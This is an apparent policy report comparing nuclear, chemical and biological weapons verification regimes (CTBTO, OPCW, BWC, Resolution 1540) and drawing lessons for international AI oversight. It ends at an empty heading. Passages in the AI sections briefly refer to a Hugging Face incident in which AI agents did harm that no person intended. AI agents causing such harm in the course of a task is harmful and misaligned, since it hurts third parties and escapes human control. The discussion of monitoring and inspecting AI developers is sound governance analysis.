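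Vibrations and sound can show that something exploded, and where, but only radioactive material can show that the explosion was nuclear. The most useful traces are forms of xenon, a gas that can seep out of a sealed underground test. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts use weather models to work out where the air came from.

Stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, mostly in near real time, over satellite, mobile or cable links. Software there looks for signals at different stations that could have the same source, then finds the place and time that best fit the arrival times. Analysts correct the results and issue a bulletin of events, most of which are earthquakes.

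According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, members receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected test within hours. Reports of any radioactive traces come later, since the air has to reach a station first. Members can also get the raw recordings through a secure account. A state that pays the lowest rate on the UN's scale of dues, 0.001%, owes roughly $1,400 a year for this and has the same right to the data as the United States.

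### North Korea's test of September 2017

On 3 September 2017 North Korea exploded its sixth and largest nuclear device inside a mountain at Punggye-ri. The vibrations would have reached the network's station at Wonju, in South Korea, about a minute later. The CTBTO used data from 189 stations to estimate the location, and its analysts put the magnitude at 6.07.

CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) compares North Korea's 2017 nuclear test with its first, in 2006. The 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.08, and only 22 stations contributed data. The area in which the explosion probably took place shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 109 in 2017, partly because the bomb was bigger and partly because the network had grown.

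The CTBTO sent members the data in near real time, followed by the reviewed results, and held briefings for them. It did not estimate for them how powerful the bomb was, and governments reached very different answers. One standard formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons of TNT)

South Korea's own instruments gave a magnitude of 5.7, which corresponds to about 46 kilotons, and its government announced an estimate of 50. Japan used the CTBTO's revised figure of 6.1, which corresponds to about 158 kilotons, and announced 160. The difference of 0.4 in magnitude more than tripled the estimated yield. The conversion from magnitude to yield also depends on the rock and the depth of the explosion, which outsiders could only estimate.

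North Korea announced the test the same day, so nobody needed the network to establish that it was nuclear. Governments made the political judgement. Many condemned the test, and on 11 September the UN Security Council voted unanimously to tighten sanctions. North Korea's six tests show that the network can quickly detect and locate an explosion of this size. But North Korea announced all of them, so they do not show how well members would settle a dispute about a test that a government denied.

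### A disputed signal from China

Such a dispute arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) explains that the American case drew on recordings from one of the network's own stations, PS23 in Kazakhstan. A US official put the event's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denied conducting a test.

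The CTBTO (2026) confirmed in a statement on 17 February that its network had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can only identify tests equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The CTBTO concluded that it could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

Outside experts also looked for evidence of the alleged test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was inconclusive. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed the seismic recordings using a technique that searches for weak signals by comparing them with those of known events.

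A government with no seismologists had the right to the same recordings as the United States but could do little with them. It had to decide whether to believe the United States or China, and the CTBTO could not tell it which was right. In easier cases, analysis can clear a state of suspicion. Methods for telling explosions from earthquakes helped confirm that two small events the network detected in northern Iran in October 2024 were natural, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*.

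By design, the treaty leaves states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This probably makes it easier for rivals to host stations and accept the data, since the secretariat never has to accuse a member. But it disadvantages members that cannot analyse the data themselves.

### Data centres for states without analysts

The CTBTO encourages each member to set up a *national data centre*, an office that receives the data, analyses events of concern and advises the government. The centre can be small, and a geological survey or university can run it. The CTBTO supplies free software, including the program its own analysts use to examine radioactive samples.

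By August 2025, about 2,000 people in 153 states had permission to use the network's data. The other 34 members were entitled to access but did not have it. The CTBTO acknowledges that some states with access make little use of it, so at most 153 states follow what the network detects.

The National Data Centres for All programme has tried to close this gap since 2022. By the end of 2025 it had helped 17 states set up or revive a centre, most recently Latvia and Somalia, and 19 had received equipment. About 560 technical staff, station operators and experts attended training events in 2025. The CTBTO was still assessing the programme's effect, partly by checking how much the new centres used the data.

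Many governments care more about earthquakes and tsunamis than about nuclear tests. The network's recordings help with all three, and 22 states have agreements to use them for tsunami warnings. A government seismologist who mainly watches for earthquakes could also advise on a suspected test, which makes the expertise easier to justify in a small budget.

Hosting a station can be harder than receiving data. The CTBTO's budget covers most stations, but under the treaty, host states must pay to run the 120 *auxiliary* seismic stations, which help locate events more precisely. Some developing countries have struggled to do this. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped pay for repairs, and two Indonesian stations started working again in 2025. On average, certified auxiliary stations delivered 84% of their expected data in 2024, compared with 88% for the main seismic stations,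 so the arrangement has weakened the network less than one might expect.

### Who pays, and who falls behind

The CTBTO's 2026 budget is $139.3 million, about a quarter of the IAEA's. Members' dues follow the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted for membership, so the United States and China each owe roughly a fifth of the total.

The largest members have been among the late payers. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94% a year earlier. The United States had paid only part of its share, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). By 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part. The United States was on neither published list. China had paid in full by the end of 2025, so its partial payment by August 2026 may only reflect when it usually pays.

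A member that falls behind on its payments keeps its access to the data. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States, then in arrears, was still entitled to everything the stations recorded, although Americans could not get jobs at the CTBTO until it paid. This helps poor states that miss a payment, but it also allows a rich state to keep using a network that others are paying for.

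The United States had better sensors than any other state, but its intelligence officials still wanted it to help fund the CTBTO's shared network, because the CTBTO could put stations in countries such as China and Iran that American monitors could not enter.

### No inspections until nine more states ratify

Inspectors would probably have to visit the site to settle a case like Lop Nor. They could look for disturbed ground, measure aftershocks and test for radioactive gases in the soil. The treaty allows these inspections only once it is in force.

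The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when negotiators finished the text. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. All nine governments have nuclear expertise, so lack of capacity does not explain the missing ratifications. Many of the 178 states that have ratified have no nuclear industry.

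If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, any party could request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and at least 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council would have to approve it. In October and November 2026, about 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It was the first full exercise since 2014, and nobody has carried out a real inspection under the treaty.

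### What a shared network could see of AI

Training an AI model sends no comparable signal across borders. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. Most proposed ways of finding out need help from the operator, the chip maker or the host government. The computing power used in training is also a less reliable measure of danger than the strength of the tremor from a nuclear test, which increases with the size of the bomb. A newer model may be more capable than an older one that took more computing power to train.

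A central body could still collect some evidence without a developer's permission. Satellite images, company accounts and trade records would help it keep a list of large computing clusters, though it would miss some. Victims such as Hugging Face could report incidents to it directly.

Released models are the closest equivalent to a seismic wave because they cross borders. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a shared laboratory anywhere can download and test them. The laboratory could also test closed models that companies sell to the public, but less thoroughly, and the company could change the model the next day. A regular bulletin of test results, incidents and known clusters would give the example state's five-person regulator much better information than it could get from the news.

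The bulletin would have to differ from the CTBTO's in two ways. First, the laboratory would have to withhold some of the evidence behind its findings, because a detailed record of how a model helped testers to plan a biological attack is not safe to send to 187 governments, as seismic recordings are. Members therefore could not check the findings as fully as they can check the location of an explosion. Second, the laboratory would have to explain what its results meant. If it sent only raw test scores, the five-person regulator would be as poorly placed to interpret them as a state without seismologists was to interpret the Lop Nor data. But calling a particular company's model dangerous would probably lead to the kind of dispute with that company's government that the CTBTO has mostly avoided.

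Even a well-funded laboratory of this kind would learn little about unreleased models that companies use internally. Outsiders could have tested the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident beforehand only if OpenAI had let them or a government had forced OpenAI to let them.

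## Chemical weapons: declarations, inspections and help with national law

International inspectors already have the right to enter the premises of private chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that the treaty's 193 members comply. Wasil and colleagues point out that its founders modelled it on the IAEA. However, the industry it inspects is much bigger than the nuclear industry and mostly private. Many chemicals with everyday uses are also weapon ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas.

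The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, because a list of banned substances would either shut down ordinary factories or leave gaps. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and amount fit that use. The OPCW uses lists to determine which factories must report and admit inspectors.

### Three schedules and a catch-all class

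The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a broad class for other organic chemicals.

| Class | Examples | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no civilian use | Sarin, VX, ricin | Over 100 g, for research or medical sites | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: ingredients and toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Over 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
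| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, formaldehyde | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

Companies report their figures to a national authority, which combines them into yearly declarations to the OPCW. By the end of March 2026, 24 states had declared the Schedule 1 work they planned for that year, and three states had missed the October deadline, according to the OPCW (2026).

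The OPCW then selects sites, partly at random. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site and five days' notice for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites. They compare the plant with its declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that a network of approved laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests, can analyse samples off site.

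The treaty limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 40 sites can therefore receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive only 20, or one for every 50. The rule protects companies from constant visits, but it also means that countries with the largest chemical industries can have the smallest share of their sites inspected.

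The total number of industrial inspections the OPCW plans each year has also fallen, from 241 to 200 in both 2024 and 2025. The UK government was still calling for a return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

A member that suspects another of cheating can use a stronger tool, the *challenge inspection*. It can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in the other member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This formally goes well beyond the IAEA's powers, but no member appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser would risk embarrassment if inspectors found nothing, and a retaliatory inspection of its own sites.

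The OPCW's staff cannot fill that gap. In March 2026 then director-general Fernando Arias told the Council that staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026)). No state had made a sufficiently substantiated request.

### What every member must do at home

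Even a country without a chemical industry has to set up a national authority and pass a law. The law must ban the country's people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, set criminal penalties, and apply to the country's citizens abroad. It must also control listed chemicals and require traders to report imports and exports. Countries with declarable factories need further rules, including a legal right of entry for inspectors and protection for any confidential information they see.

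Setting up a national authority has been much easier for members than passing a law. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that all 193 members except Somalia had a national authority by 31 July 2025. It also counts the members whose laws covered all, some or none of the basic requirements.

| Region | Full | Partial | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|
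| Africa | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| All members | 130 | 36 | 27 |

In 2013, 107 states had full legislation. The number has since grown by about two a year, and at that pace the remaining 63 would need over 30 years to adopt it.

Poverty explains only some of this. Burundi and the Central African Republic have full legislation, while the Bahamas and Barbados have reported none and Iceland's is incomplete. The OPCW found that some governments gave the law low priority, or had to explain it again to new ministers after an election. In several countries, officials left and nobody had kept proper records. Only "a few" reported that they lacked the expertise to draft the law. This looks more like the neglect behind the old nuclear small quantities protocols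 than defiance. However, governments supply the information themselves, and only nine of the 27 without a law answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

A complete law is also weak evidence of how the government itself behaves. Sudan, which faces those allegations of chemical attacks, is among the 130.

### Drafting, training and emergency help

The OPCW offers model provisions that governments can adapt, and its lawyers comment on drafts. In the year to July 2025, they reviewed texts from six states. Staff also ran two forums where officials looked for gaps in their own laws, arranged mentoring partnerships among ten countries, and brought in four senior decision-makers from one state to learn why a stalled bill mattered. This last step seems well suited to the problem, since a draft often already exists. Of the 27 countries without a law, 25 had told the OPCW they were working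 on one.

A programme for Africa helps governments draft legislation, and a regional conference that year brought together African governments without complete laws. The OPCW also signed an agreement with the Community of Portuguese-Speaking Countries, six of whose members are African, so that more officials could get help in Portuguese. The results have been modest. Worldwide, the number of states with full legislation rose by two, the Philippines and Samoa. Samoa's legislation followed several years of closer contact between OPCW staff and Pacific governments.

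The OPCW holds technical training at its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened near The Hague in 2023. Members can also ask for protection against chemical attack, and Ukraine has made the most visible recent use of this right. By November 2025, 120 Ukrainian specialists had taken courses at the centre on collecting samples for investigations, and another 157 had taken online courses on emergency response, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Ukraine also received 90 chemical detectors. Voluntary donations paid for this.

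Ukrainian investigators used the training to collect soil and grenades from the front. Two approved laboratories, working separately, found CS in the samples, a riot-control agent that the treaty bans as a weapon of war. Ukraine had asked only for help identifying the chemical, so the OPCW did not determine who had used it.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since 2000 they have also been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. They can export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with an assurance that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes.

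These limits gave companies a reason to lobby for membership. A factory in a country outside the treaty could lose suppliers and customers, and its losses would grow as more of the countries it traded with joined. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association argued for joining, even though its members would have to admit inspectors. It warned that staying out could cost them some $600 million a year in sales.

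It is hard to establish how many countries joined for this reason, because most would probably have joined anyway. In 2025 only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside. Egypt and Israel both have sizeable chemical industries, so trade limits evidently do not outweigh a strong security motive for staying out. The incentive also ends once a country joins. The 27 members without a law face no trade limits under these rules, which may be one reason countries have been much quicker to join than to pass full legislation.

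### Syria under Assad

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

A state must normally destroy its chemical weapons itself, at its own expense, but Syria was in a civil war, so other countries did most of the work. Syrian forces brought the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. An American crew on a ship in the Mediterranean neutralised the most dangerous chemicals, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States handled most of the rest. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. OPCW staff later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared (OPCW, 2026).

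This wartime disarmament was remarkable, but it covered only what Assad's government chose to declare. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. Documents and visits after Assad's fall confirmed that the government had deliberately left out much of its programme.

Chemical attacks also continued. In April 2020 an OPCW investigation found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Latamneh three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In July 2020, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, and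 in April 2021 the members took away its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation.

Newsday reports that no member had received such a penalty before, but it did Assad little harm because Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents. Stronger measures depended on the UN Security Council, where Assad's ally Russia had a veto and had already used it in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation. The team that identified the attackers could not enter Syria until February 2025. It could establish responsibility from evidence gathered elsewhere, but neither the team nor the OPCW's members could make the government give up its remaining weapons.

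### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate but told the OPCW in March 2025 that it lacked the means to do what the treaty required, and the OPCW agreed. More than 100 places might have been part of the old programme, and somebody had to find them, clear mines, secure the roads and arrange medical evacuation before inspectors could visit. The government did not fully control parts of the Latakia region.

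The OPCW listed what Syria needed so that other members could offer it, supplied templates for destruction plans, and from October 2025 kept a rotating team in Damascus. That month its Council also allowed weapons to be destroyed on site if moving them was too dangerous (OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025)). In January 2026 the Syrian government handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. All this was possible because Syria wanted it, but much of the money and equipment still had to come from other states. Abdulghany cites an estimate of €12.3 million in additional needs for 2027 alone.

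An episode that January shows how easily a state's lack of capacity can look like evasion. Former weapons experts had told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and its staff advised the authorities to keep them safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said someone had taken them away on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

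Under Assad, most governments would have assumed a cover-up. This time Syria opened an investigation, and the OPCW informed all members but kept working with the government. The facts about the cylinders were not enough to show which explanation was right, but the government's conduct elsewhere, especially its willingness to open sites and hand over records, made an innocent one more believable.

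In June 2026 Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage sites and hidden munitions, according to Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026). On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

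Members had to relax their own rule to restore Syria's rights. The 2021 decision required Syria to meet every demand first, but in November 2025 the members let the Council take progress into account, for Syria only. In late June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. On the evidence the OPCW had, I think the members were right, because keeping the penalty would have punished a cooperative government for its predecessor's secrecy. But the OPCW must now rely on its judgement of a government's intentions while most of the factual questions remain open.

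### What AI oversight could borrow

An AI treaty could also bind private companies through national law. The example state would adapt a model law that required owners of large data centres to declare them, gave international inspectors a right of entry and set penalties for lying. The state's five regulators could forward the declarations without being able to assess them, as a small chemical authority does with a factory's figures.

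Trade reports would provide a partial check on declarations. Both the exporting and the importing country report transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their reports. If a chip-exporting country reported a shipment that was missing from the example state's declaration, the AI body would have reason to ask the state about it.

Trade secrets would be harder to protect in AI inspections than in chemical ones. The OPCW has strict rules on confidential information, and during a challenge inspection a company can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. That works because inspectors mainly check what is in the pipes and tanks. At an AI company, most of the evidence is on the computers, and the model's weights are among the company's most valuable secrets.

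Chemical inspectors can set their instruments to reveal only whether a sample contains a chemical relevant to the treaty, which keeps the rest of the company's recipe hidden. This technique may be more useful for AI. An evaluation could run on the developer's own machines and release only the result. Inspectors would then need proof that the model tested was the one the developer actually used, whereas there is much less doubt about the source of a chemical sample taken directly from a pipe.

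Thresholds for AI would also go out of date faster. A tonne of a nerve-agent ingredient is about as dangerous now as it was in 1997, but developers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less compute. The OPCW's experience suggests that national laws would lag behind each update. In 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, its members agreed to add that family of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The change took effect internationally in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 members were known to have it in their national law, and another 12 were working on it.

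Part of the delay comes from how countries write their laws. Some laws refer directly to the treaty's lists, so a change to the lists can apply at home automatically. Other countries copy the lists into a law or regulation, which they then have to amend when the lists change. A model AI law should probably refer to a threshold that the international body keeps up to date, although some parliaments would object to letting outsiders change what counts as a crime.

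The convention's definition of chemical weapons by purpose has held up much better over time than its schedules, which list specific chemicals. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, which the schedules don't include. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, wherever it comes from.

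A similar ban on using AI to cause mass harm would cover models that nobody has built yet. But it would not specify which models a company must report or test in advance, and it would be hard to apply to incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the AI agents did harm that no person is known to have intended.

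## Biological weapons and Resolution 1540: duties without an inspectorate

Chemical weapons inspectors can enter a private factory, but no international body has a standing right to inspect laboratories for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Both rely on governments to enforce the rules on their own territory.

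### The ban and the office behind it

The convention has 189 members. It bans them from ever developing, making, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, or helping anyone else to do so, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Like the chemical treaty, the convention defines the weapons by purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, as long as the type and quantity suit a peaceful use. Each member must also take any necessary measures to stop people on its territory from making such weapons, but the treaty does not list them, so each government decides what is enough.

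Biological laboratories would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants. An inspector can weigh uranium and check whether any is missing, but can learn little from a laboratory's stock records, because someone who steals a single vial of bacteria can grow more. The same fermenters can also make vaccines or weapons. AI models raise a similar problem to the stolen vial, because a copied file of weights works as well as the original.

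The convention has no organisation like the IAEA or the OPCW. Its Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva, has four staff, and the fourth post ends in 2027 unless members renew it. The convention's whole annual budget was just over $2.1 million in September 2024 (according to an introduction titled *Biological Weapons Convention*), which is less than the test-ban organisation spends in a week.

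A member that suspects another of cheating can call a meeting to discuss it or ask the Security Council to investigate. Russia tried both in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The members' meeting reached no consensus, and the Council then rejected Russia's request for an investigation. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022), a network of non-governmental groups, reported that experts familiar with peaceful research saw nothing in the published evidence to support the claim. Rejecting the request may have been reasonable given the weak evidence, but a well-supported request against Russia or the United States could have failed too, because either country could have vetoed an investigation of itself.

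The UN secretary-general has a separate power to investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a list of specialists who could be sent to investigate, which had 649 names in July 2026, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Investigators were last sent in 2013, to look into the alleged use of chemical weapons in Syria. The power applies only once somebody appears to have used a weapon, so it would not help to find a secret programme.

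### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, committed the largest known violation. During the 1970s and 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people to develop and produce biological weapons, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980 but could not send anyone to check. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

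Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on states' own reports. That is a fair reading, though inspectors might still have missed the programme. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors who were visiting the same site. An inspectorate would at least have given other governments a way to request access to Sverdlovsk.

### Yearly reports that few governments read

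In 1986, members agreed to exchange information every year through what they call *confidence-building measures*. Each government fills in forms about its high-security laboratories, biological defence research, vaccine plants, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons work. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. The Soviet Union took part but left out the weapons programme it was still running.

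For decades, most members did not file reports. The number filed first passed half the membership in 2021 and reached a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, members had filed 108 for that year. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, gave more detail in an August 2025 briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025).

| | 2020 | 2025, by mid-August |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed by the April deadline | 39 | 67 |
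| Members filing for the first time | 1 | 9 |
| Members that had never filed | 62 | 35 |

Training probably explains part of this improvement. Since 2022 the support unit had held 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 member states, concentrating on countries that had never filed or filed irregularly. Feakes said that the first report is the hardest and that countries tend to continue once they have filed one. This is a good result for a unit of four people, and it suggests that many reports were missing because governments did not know how to write them.

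Many of the officials responsible said they had no legal power to demand information from other ministries or from laboratories, and some said they lacked technical knowledge or time. In late 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for national contact points. It found that 42% had worked on the reports for only one or two years, and almost half wanted guidance or significant help.

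In the same survey, however, 29% of respondents said they never looked at other countries' reports and 30% said they hardly did, while only 7% looked regularly. About 65% of the reports filed in 2025 were open only to other governments, so outside researchers could not check them. The support unit can collect and distribute reports, but it has no mandate to judge their accuracy. *BWC confidence building measures* concludes that the system has not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance, citing low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis.

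Feakes told members that the reports were not designed to assess compliance. A complete report from a government with a secret programme would look much like one from an honest government. The reports are better at showing which governments need help. If a government leaves three forms blank, for example, the support unit knows where to send a trainer.

### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have given the convention an inspectorate. By early 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, and created an organisation to visit some of them at random and investigate suspected violations.

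On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. American negotiators argued that inspections would add little security, because inspectors would be unlikely to detect a weapons programme that could fit into a small building and use ordinary equipment. They also argued that visits could expose American defences against biological attack and the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies.

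Supporters, including the European Union, thought inspections would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not claim that inspectors would find everything. A government that cheated would have to keep a false declaration consistent for years, while inspectors might visit any site it had listed. Companies already accepted chemical inspections under rules that protect confidential information. These arguments are stronger against the objection about trade secrets than against the one about detection, because a secret programme could still have avoided every declared site.

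Disagreement over export controls was another obstacle to the protocol. Several developing countries wanted it to limit richer states' controls on biological equipment, which they saw as a barrier to their own medicine and industry. They relied on the convention's Article X, which promises members the fullest possible exchange in biology for peaceful purposes. Exporting states refused to give up their right to decide what to sell and to whom. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that, without a protocol, each member still decides for itself what the promise requires.

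The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to end the talks. CBW Events, the website of Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings since 2006, notes that the work could otherwise have continued, as some delegates wanted. It is less clear that it should have, because an inspectorate that could not enter the country with the world's largest biotechnology industry would have missed a lot, and American companies' competitors would have had a reason to stay out too.

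### The working group set up in 2022

Members did not formally return to verification for 21 years, until December 2022, when they created a working group to recommend ways to strengthen the convention, with 15 days of meetings a year until the end of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reports that they agreed on the group only after dropping many proposals in the previous day's draft that were more ambitious.

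The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which negotiators have since revised, proposes modest changes. It would expand the support unit from four staff to seven and create two bodies, one to organise scientific and technical help for members and another to advise them on new developments in biology. Governments that struggle with the yearly reports could file them in stages, with help from a network of volunteer experts.

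On verification, the draft proposed another working group to study inspections, compulsory declarations and a possible new organisation, and to report to the conference due in 2032. Even if everything went well, inspectors would be unlikely to start work before the mid-2030s.

The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. The members' annual meeting followed, with 119 delegations in Geneva for a planned three days of discussion. According to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and finished on the first day. CBW Events reported that about a dozen delegations spoke about the dispute and none explicitly supported Russia's position. South Africa, speaking for the African members, warned that failing to discuss substantive issues could reduce confidence in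 the convention.

By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in private talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because delegates can withdraw their agreement to any paragraph if the whole report fails, and the remaining text contained the hardest disputes, including export restrictions, whether the new bodies would also need consensus, and who could pay into a fund for technical help. India pointed out that the fund had begun as a charge on all members and had become voluntary during the search for consensus. The United States then objected to contributions from donors that are not member states, a restriction that would exclude the European Union.

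The talks were also hard to follow for governments with few diplomats. In August the chairman divided the disputes among small groups that met at the same time, and several delegations had only one person available. According to the United Nations transcript, even Australia, which called itself a small delegation, told the session's closing meeting that it could not be in all the rooms at once. Donors paid for 33 experts from developing countries to attend.

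The group was due to open its last session on 7 December 2026 and would have five working days to finish. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was hopeful but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### What Resolution 1540 requires

Early in 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that had sold nuclear weapons technology abroad. The existing treaties mostly covered the actions of governments and bound only the states that had joined them. That April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on every UN member.

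Resolution 1540 requires states to give no support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, moving or using such weapons. They must also control the related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders and licensing exports. The resolution doesn't define the "appropriate effective" measures it requires, so a country with two small laboratories can do less than one with a large drug industry, but neither can be sure when it has done enough.

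A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution with the help of a small group of experts. It has no inspectors and visits a country only by invitation. For each state, the experts fill in a *matrix*, a table of the measures the resolution calls for. They take the entries mainly from the state's reports and published laws, then send the table to the government for comment. One row might show whether the state has made it a crime to produce biological weapons, and another whether it licenses exports of dangerous microbes.

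The matrix records the measures a state has adopted on paper. It can show that a law requires customs officers to check shipments, but not whether they actually do so. The committee says the matrices are for planning assistance and do not measure compliance.

By the comprehensive review in 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report. Controls on biological materials have generally lagged behind those on nuclear and chemical materials. A likely reason is that the nuclear and chemical treaties have organisations that keep asking governments for declarations and laws. The review described full implementation as a long-term task, and the Security Council extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

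### Matching requests with donors

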